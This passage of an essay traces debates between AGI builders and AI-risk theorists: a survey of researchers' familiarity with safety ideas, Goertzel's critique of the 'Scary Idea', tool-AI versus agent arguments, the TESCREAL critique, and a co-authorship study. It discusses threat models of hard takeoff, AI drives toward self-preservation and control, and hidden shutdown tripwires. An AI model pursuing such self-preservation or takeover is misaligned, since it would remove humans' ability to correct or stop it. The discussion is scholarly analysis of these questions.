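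Tallinn didn't say how many developers he had spoken to. Looks evidently knew about the risks already, as did the AGI researchers who had heard Omohundro in Memphis three years earlier. The remark probably describes AI developers in general better than it describes the small community that had put AGI and the Singularity on separate lists.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table gives the percentage who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

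| Idea | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values and interests) | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (agents with different goals tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 80% |
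| Logistic regression (a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes) | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data) | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields (a way to represent which variables depend directly on which) | 41% | 44% |

Only 21% of respondents knew well, or knew a fair amount about, instrumental convergence, the general form of Omohundro's argument about AI drives. But 41% barely knew Markov random fields, even though machine-learning forums never excluded the topic. Some of what Field found is researchers' ignorance of specialities other than their own. Coherent extrapolated volition is also one institute's proposal, so a person could understand the risks without having heard of it.

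Some respondents seem to have known the ideas without knowing the names for them. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what Omohundro had argued. 77% also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field suspects that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others, but the first group was so small that 15% is about four people. Some people may also have read the research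 because they were already worried about AI.

Field also ran a small experiment. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short passage and rated the statements again. Some read a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, some read part of Joy's essay, and others read a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. A comparison group read a Wired article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to rule out chance. People can't learn much from a few minutes of reading, and only 87 participants got that far in the survey. Still, if ignorance were the main reason experts were calm, you would expect Russell's warning to have had a clearer effect.

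Topic rules probably didn't cause much of the ignorance that does exist. Few NeurIPS authors can ever have subscribed to one of Goertzel's lists, so the lists' rules can't have kept arguments from most of them. A better explanation is researchers' reluctance to speculate, which AAAI's 2025 panel says they learned from the AI winters. That reluctance also separates the two subjects, but no list's charter required it, and merging two mailing lists wouldn't have ended it.

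The best reply to this argument is that builders can learn about risks without constantly discussing them. A structural engineer doesn't need to read seismologists' email, because building codes include their results. This works only if the people who study the danger can produce something builders can use. Tallinn himself told Karnofsky that tools for making AGI safer would be more valuable than awareness, and that he would like to see more of them.

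### Risk theorists who don't build

Tallinn had in mind tools such as a "tripwire", a mechanism the AGI would not notice that would shut it down if it behaved in ways its makers did not expect. Karnofsky thought this was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. His objection contains most of the case against having risk theorists work apart from AGI researchers. A safety measure has to fit the machine, and people who don't follow the engineering will probably guess wrong about the machine and spend years on protections against a system that nobody builds.

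Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. He thought the idea of Friendly AI was so vague that it most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what people imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off.

Karnofsky then described by email a machine that he thought the institute had overlooked. It would be a program with a very good prediction function that took data and a possible action and printed what was likely to happen. Like Google Maps, it would show a route without driving the car. It would never need to rewrite its own source code, the danger that most worried the institute. Tallinn answered that such a machine would be safe only until somebody connected it to a simple "master" program, which would repeatedly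 query it for the best next step and carry out the answers. Karnofsky thought connecting a car to Google Maps in this way was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person.

Karnofsky and Tallinn each predicted part of what happened. Language models learn to predict text, and they became powerful without rewriting their own code, much as Karnofsky expected. Companies then wrote programs that query the models repeatedly and act on the answers, as Tallinn had feared. Neither man was building an AGI, so people outside the laboratories could evidently reason well about one. But the two made progress only after Karnofsky described a specific program, including the line that prints the result.

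Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint about the institute's picture of intelligence eight years earlier. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he objected that the institute's analysis relied on Bayesian reasoning, or adjusting probabilities as evidence comes in. He thought intelligence also required sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. This gap affected the institute's safety guidelines. One, for example, required an AI to model the process that had created it. Hibbard pointed out that anything intelligent would have to model the world anyway, so the institute's theory of safety included something its theory of intelligence lacked.

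His other main complaint was that the institute ignored politics. The institute had written that regulation would be unworkable and also unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, and that the corporations and governments that owned them, rather than the researchers, would choose the goals and would want profit or power. The guidelines also used words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without defining them, and he expected those owners to define them to suit themselves. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force governments to regulate AI.

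Hibbard was right about reinforcement learning, which is now a standard part of training, and about who would own the computers. His point about undefined words is also a good argument against sorting posts by subject, because the political danger came from a gap in a technical specification. He posted the critique both to SL4 and to an AGI mailing list that was evidently running a year before Goertzel set up his pair of lists. A lively discussion followed on SL4. Goertzel thought the key disagreement was about how quickly the Singularity would develop, and the institute asked Hibbard to draft a regulation that a government could enforce, which he did. Separate lists didn't prevent this exchange, but it depended on someone being willing to write for both.

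### The Scary Idea

In October 2010 Goertzel described his latest AGI project on his blog, and many readers influenced by the Singularity Institute commented. Some hoped the project would fail because otherwise it might kill everybody, and one wrote that going ahead without being completely sure of its safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel, who had once held a research title at the institute and still advised it, replied on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

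The Scary Idea, as he put it, is that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race against its will. He had not found a clear argument for this anywhere, though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. So he put one together from what people around the institute had told him:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
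2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself enormously and people have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI started from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff is very likely to produce something that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

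Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if you accepted the premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some feeling of connection with other beings. He doubted that human values were fragile, since they had changed throughout history and taken many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that level to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong opinion about what would follow a takeoff, because he thought it would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could discover only by experimenting with early versions.

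His answer about values is the weakest. Values have changed a great deal over history, but always among people with human bodies, human parents and a need for one another, and an AGI might have none of these. His doubts about the takeoff are better, because "highly likely" is a strong claim. If *h* is the probability of a hard takeoff and *b* is the probability that it goes badly without a proof of safety, the risk from this route is *h* × *b*. For the risk to be 90%, *h* and *b* must each be at least 90%. If you are as unsure as Goertzel was and put both at 50%, the risk is 25%.

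If the chance of extinction is 25%, the commenters who were certain of it were wrong, but the project still hardly sounds like a good idea. Goertzel replied that delay also kills. He joked that people who avoided building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries were killing his grandmother. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8 billion alive. Even if we generously assume that AGI would immediately prevent all of those deaths, and count only people alive today, a year's delay is worth it if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. So his argument works only if the risk is very small or waiting does almost nothing to reduce it.

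Goertzel also argued that nobody could prove a practical AGI safe. Physicists might revise the laws that the proof relied on, nobody knew how to define safety precisely, and he strongly suspected that any intelligent system on affordable hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. These are good objections to the institute's research programme, but not to the Scary Idea. If an unproven AGI would probably kill everyone and no proof is possible, nobody should ever build one.

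### What the institute conceded

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) returned to the dispute in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, an exchange of messages between January and March 2012. Goertzel described a class he and his father had taught at Rutgers in 2010, where a guest speaker, Anna Salamon, said that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then bring it up with care and make it part of society. By his account, she then said only that the risk was at least not zero, so it was better to be safe than sorry.

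Goertzel had had nearly the same conversation with several other people from the institute over the years. He asked the institute to withdraw the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser agreed that the idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published an argument for it that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it. Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

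A reader who didn't see the difficulty argued in the comments that a hard takeoff would quickly give an AI godlike power, and that its goals would become fixed once it understood its own workings. Unless those goals included everything that matters to people, the reader wrote, the results would be horrible, and an AI had little or no chance of arriving at human values by itself. This improves on the random-mind argument because it applies to an AI whose makers meant well but left something out. But it still assumes the sudden takeoff that Goertzel doubted, and that goals become permanent. Goertzel thought a real system might not be driven wholly by explicit goals, because pursuing them takes so much computation, and might drift away from goals he considered stupid.

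Another commenter thought LessWrong's members were picturing a program built around a mathematical ideal such as AIXI, which would pursue its goal literally, while Goertzel was picturing something partly like a person. Many designs are possible between AIXI and an emulated brain, and the commenter advised each side to start from the kind of AI the other had in mind. The commenter seems right, which means people could not settle much of the Scary Idea without discussing design. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are far from a random sample of possible minds. Goertzel's objection has held up well on that point, although a system can learn a great deal about human values without being governed by them.

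### Theory and practice

Goertzel planned to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics along with their thinking. Once researchers had a solid theory, humanity could decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. People who believed the Scary Idea could not accept this plan, because an early system might take off during the experiments. Researchers therefore couldn't settle the dispute by experiment, since it was partly about whether the experiments were safe to run.

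The LessWrong member who missed "nuts and bolts" discussion there compared most members to people still struggling with steam power while industry was already making cars, biplanes and tanks. The member thought hardly anyone there could read Goertzel's design and identify the known technical problem that would make it fail, or notice the one clever part that deserved study. The member cited an introduction to AI, apparently by Michael Wilson, who had debated Friendly AI on Goertzel's Singularity list, as an example of the writing the site lacked. The complaint matters for the Scary Idea because a person who can't judge whether a design would work can't say much about whether it would kill anyone.

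In 2013 Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the institute, by then called MIRI, had also defined its problem too narrowly. Muehlhauser had described Friendly AI research as working out how to ensure that the first self-improving machines are friendly to humans and stay that way. That description assumes that the danger comes from self-improvement and from whichever machine is first. Goertzel suggested asking how to improve the odds that the world remains acceptable by human values as AI and related technologies advance. He knew researchers with useful ideas about AI and extinction who wouldn't fit their work into the narrower question. He also asked whether some people already wanted to work on Friendly AI but were hiding their interest, as AGI researchers once had. If not, MIRI would find it harder to create a field than he had.

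Goertzel urged MIRI to look beyond philosophers and mathematicians, and asked when academic philosophers had last averted a major catastrophe. The question is a little unfair to a group warning about something that hadn't happened yet. But consulting more widely would have brought in people who could check the theorists' assumptions about machines. Goertzel noted that MIRI's meetings with Bostrom's institute at Oxford were mostly between people who already thought alike.

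### A reason to keep quiet

Safety researchers can reply that they have good reason to stay away from AGI forums. Showing that a design is dangerous may require explaining why it would work, and people who want to build it can read the explanation too. Goertzel saw that this follows from the Scary Idea. He wrote that anyone who fully accepted it should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish papers on how to build AGI, and that this was why the institute's researchers weren't doing practical AGI work.

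Suppose a paper brings AGI forward by a month and also helps make it safer. Whether the author should publish it depends on how much a month of preparation matters, and on how many readers will use the safety result instead of only the part that makes the machine work. People who agree entirely about what is in the paper could still disagree about publishing it. Someone who thinks extinction is the default outcome will want to keep nearly everything secret, while someone who thinks, as Goertzel did, that safety will come from experience with early systems will want to publish nearly everything.

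However, secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check research. People associated with the institute often hinted to Goertzel that it had made great unpublished discoveries about Friendly AI. He somewhat doubted this but couldn't rule it out, and neither could anyone else outside the institute. If researchers show their results only to people who share their assumptions, they are unlikely to find out that an assumption is wrong.

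The reply also fails to justify ignoring AGI research, because it only gives safety researchers a reason not to publish some of what they know. They could read AGI papers, attend the conferences and ask questions without giving away a design. Hibbard's complaints about undefined words and missing reinforcement learning wouldn't have helped anyone build an AGI sooner than the textbooks would. If safety researchers take the danger seriously, they also have a reason to follow the engineering more closely than anyone.

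### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think that AGI research and the idea of the Singularity come from the same set of beliefs. They call this set TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is closely related to Extropianism, and rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists think the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

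Gebru and Torres published their argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they wanted to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. They argue that the TESCREAL beliefs motivate much of the race to build AGI and grew out of the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. As a result, they say, racism, sexism, contempt for disabled people and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among those trying to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures.

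*The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published by Truthdig in a series that Torres curated, argues that both sides of the quarrel between people who promote AI and people who fear it originated in these ideologies. On this view, a moderator who keeps the Singularity off an AGI list leaves AGI as the goal but removes any discussion of where that goal came from.

The history of the two communities partly supports the first step. Hopes of immortality drew Klein to AGI, and Hassabis looked for an investor at the Singularity Summit. But AI researchers were trying to build thinking machines in the 1950s, decades before transhumanism became a movement, so people can want AGI without any of these beliefs. The AI Now Institute gives a more commercial account of the revival. It says companies such as OpenAI adopted the term in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine that would rival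 human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing. Both accounts can be true, since a founder may have believed in the Singularity and a sales department may have found that belief useful.

Ozy Brennan accepts a good part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay causes deaths. Both assume that human minds aren't special, that AI will strongly shape the future, that the world will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humans should spread among the stars. Similarly, American Republicans and Democrats share views about voting and free speech that a medieval peasant would notice. People who talk mainly to others with the same assumptions can easily miss them.

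Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as though everyone in it held all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also thinks the disagreement about priorities is mostly factual. If you expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years, you will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever you think of longtermism.

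The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects more bluntly that this form of argument could discredit anything, by putting it in an arbitrary set with several bad things. But the seven movements Gebru and Torres chose share many members and institutions, so the set isn't arbitrary. Their claim also needn't be about individuals. Globaia, which has compiled definitions and affiliations from the paper, notes that many people working on AI don't realize how close they are to these ideologies, and that the claim is about what drives the race.

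Guilt by association is a more serious problem for the step from eugenics to present harm. Even if an idea has an ugly ancestry, somebody still has to show that the ancestry causes the harm. Gebru's earlier work suggests another cause. With Joy Buolamwini, she showed that commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs were much less accurate for some groups than for others. Those programs were narrow AI, and nobody needed to believe in the Singularity to build or sell them. However, the example also supports her recommendation. Because the programs had one defined task, she and Buolamwini could measure how accurately they did it for each group.

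If Gebru and Torres are right about the shared beliefs, merging an AGI list with a Singularity list wouldn't expose those beliefs. SL4's subscribers discussed both subjects together for years, and most of them probably took for granted the assumptions Brennan lists. For those assumptions to be questioned, a forum would need people who don't hold them, such as researchers who study the harm AI does now.

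### How research camps drift apart

Researchers who study present harms and researchers who worry about advanced AI rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled a paper "safety" or "ethics" if it matched only keywords from that field, and "mixed" if it matched both. Only 9.5% were mixed.

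This division differs from the one between AGI and the Singularity. Yudkowsky's worries about extinction and a technical paper on controlling an advanced AI would both count as safety, although they might have belonged on different lists in 2004. The study is useful because it shows how far two groups of researchers can separate when they work on related problems, but it can't show how Goertzel's lists or the AGI conferences affected anyone.

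Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. Chance alone would produce about half, because the camps are of similar size. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the camps counts once in the total but once against each camp. The three percentages are exactly consistent if everyone belongs to one camp or the other. Yet 51% of these authors had a mixed record, so the calculation seems either to leave them out or to assign each of them to a camp. Either choice would make the camps look further apart than they are.

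Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people hold many of the connections between the camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the camps, compared with 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration would appear between any two groups in the same network. Their figures for distance are more convincing. Chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9% of pairs from opposite camps, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels.

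Co-authorship doesn't show who reads whom. A safety researcher could follow the work on fairness closely, cite it and never write a paper with anyone in that field. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisier sign of influence. They acknowledge that they measured social separation, which may be greater than the separation of ideas.

Topic rules can't explain much of the gap. Three of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI, and together they published only about 1,600 papers. At least three-quarters of the papers in the study therefore came from general conferences on AI, machine learning and language processing, where both camps could present their work. Roytburg and Miller blame separate funding, university departments and conferences. They also blame two long-running complaints, the ethics researchers' charge of distraction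 and the engineers' objection that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model.

Roytburg and Miller propose giving the two camps shared work, since putting them in the same place evidently isn't enough. For example, researchers could use a single benchmark to test a model's resistance to hostile prompts and its fairness between groups, which would force them to decide what to do when improving one makes the other worse. Roytburg and Miller also want conferences to create joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. Researchers with no interest in the other camp could still submit to the ordinary track.
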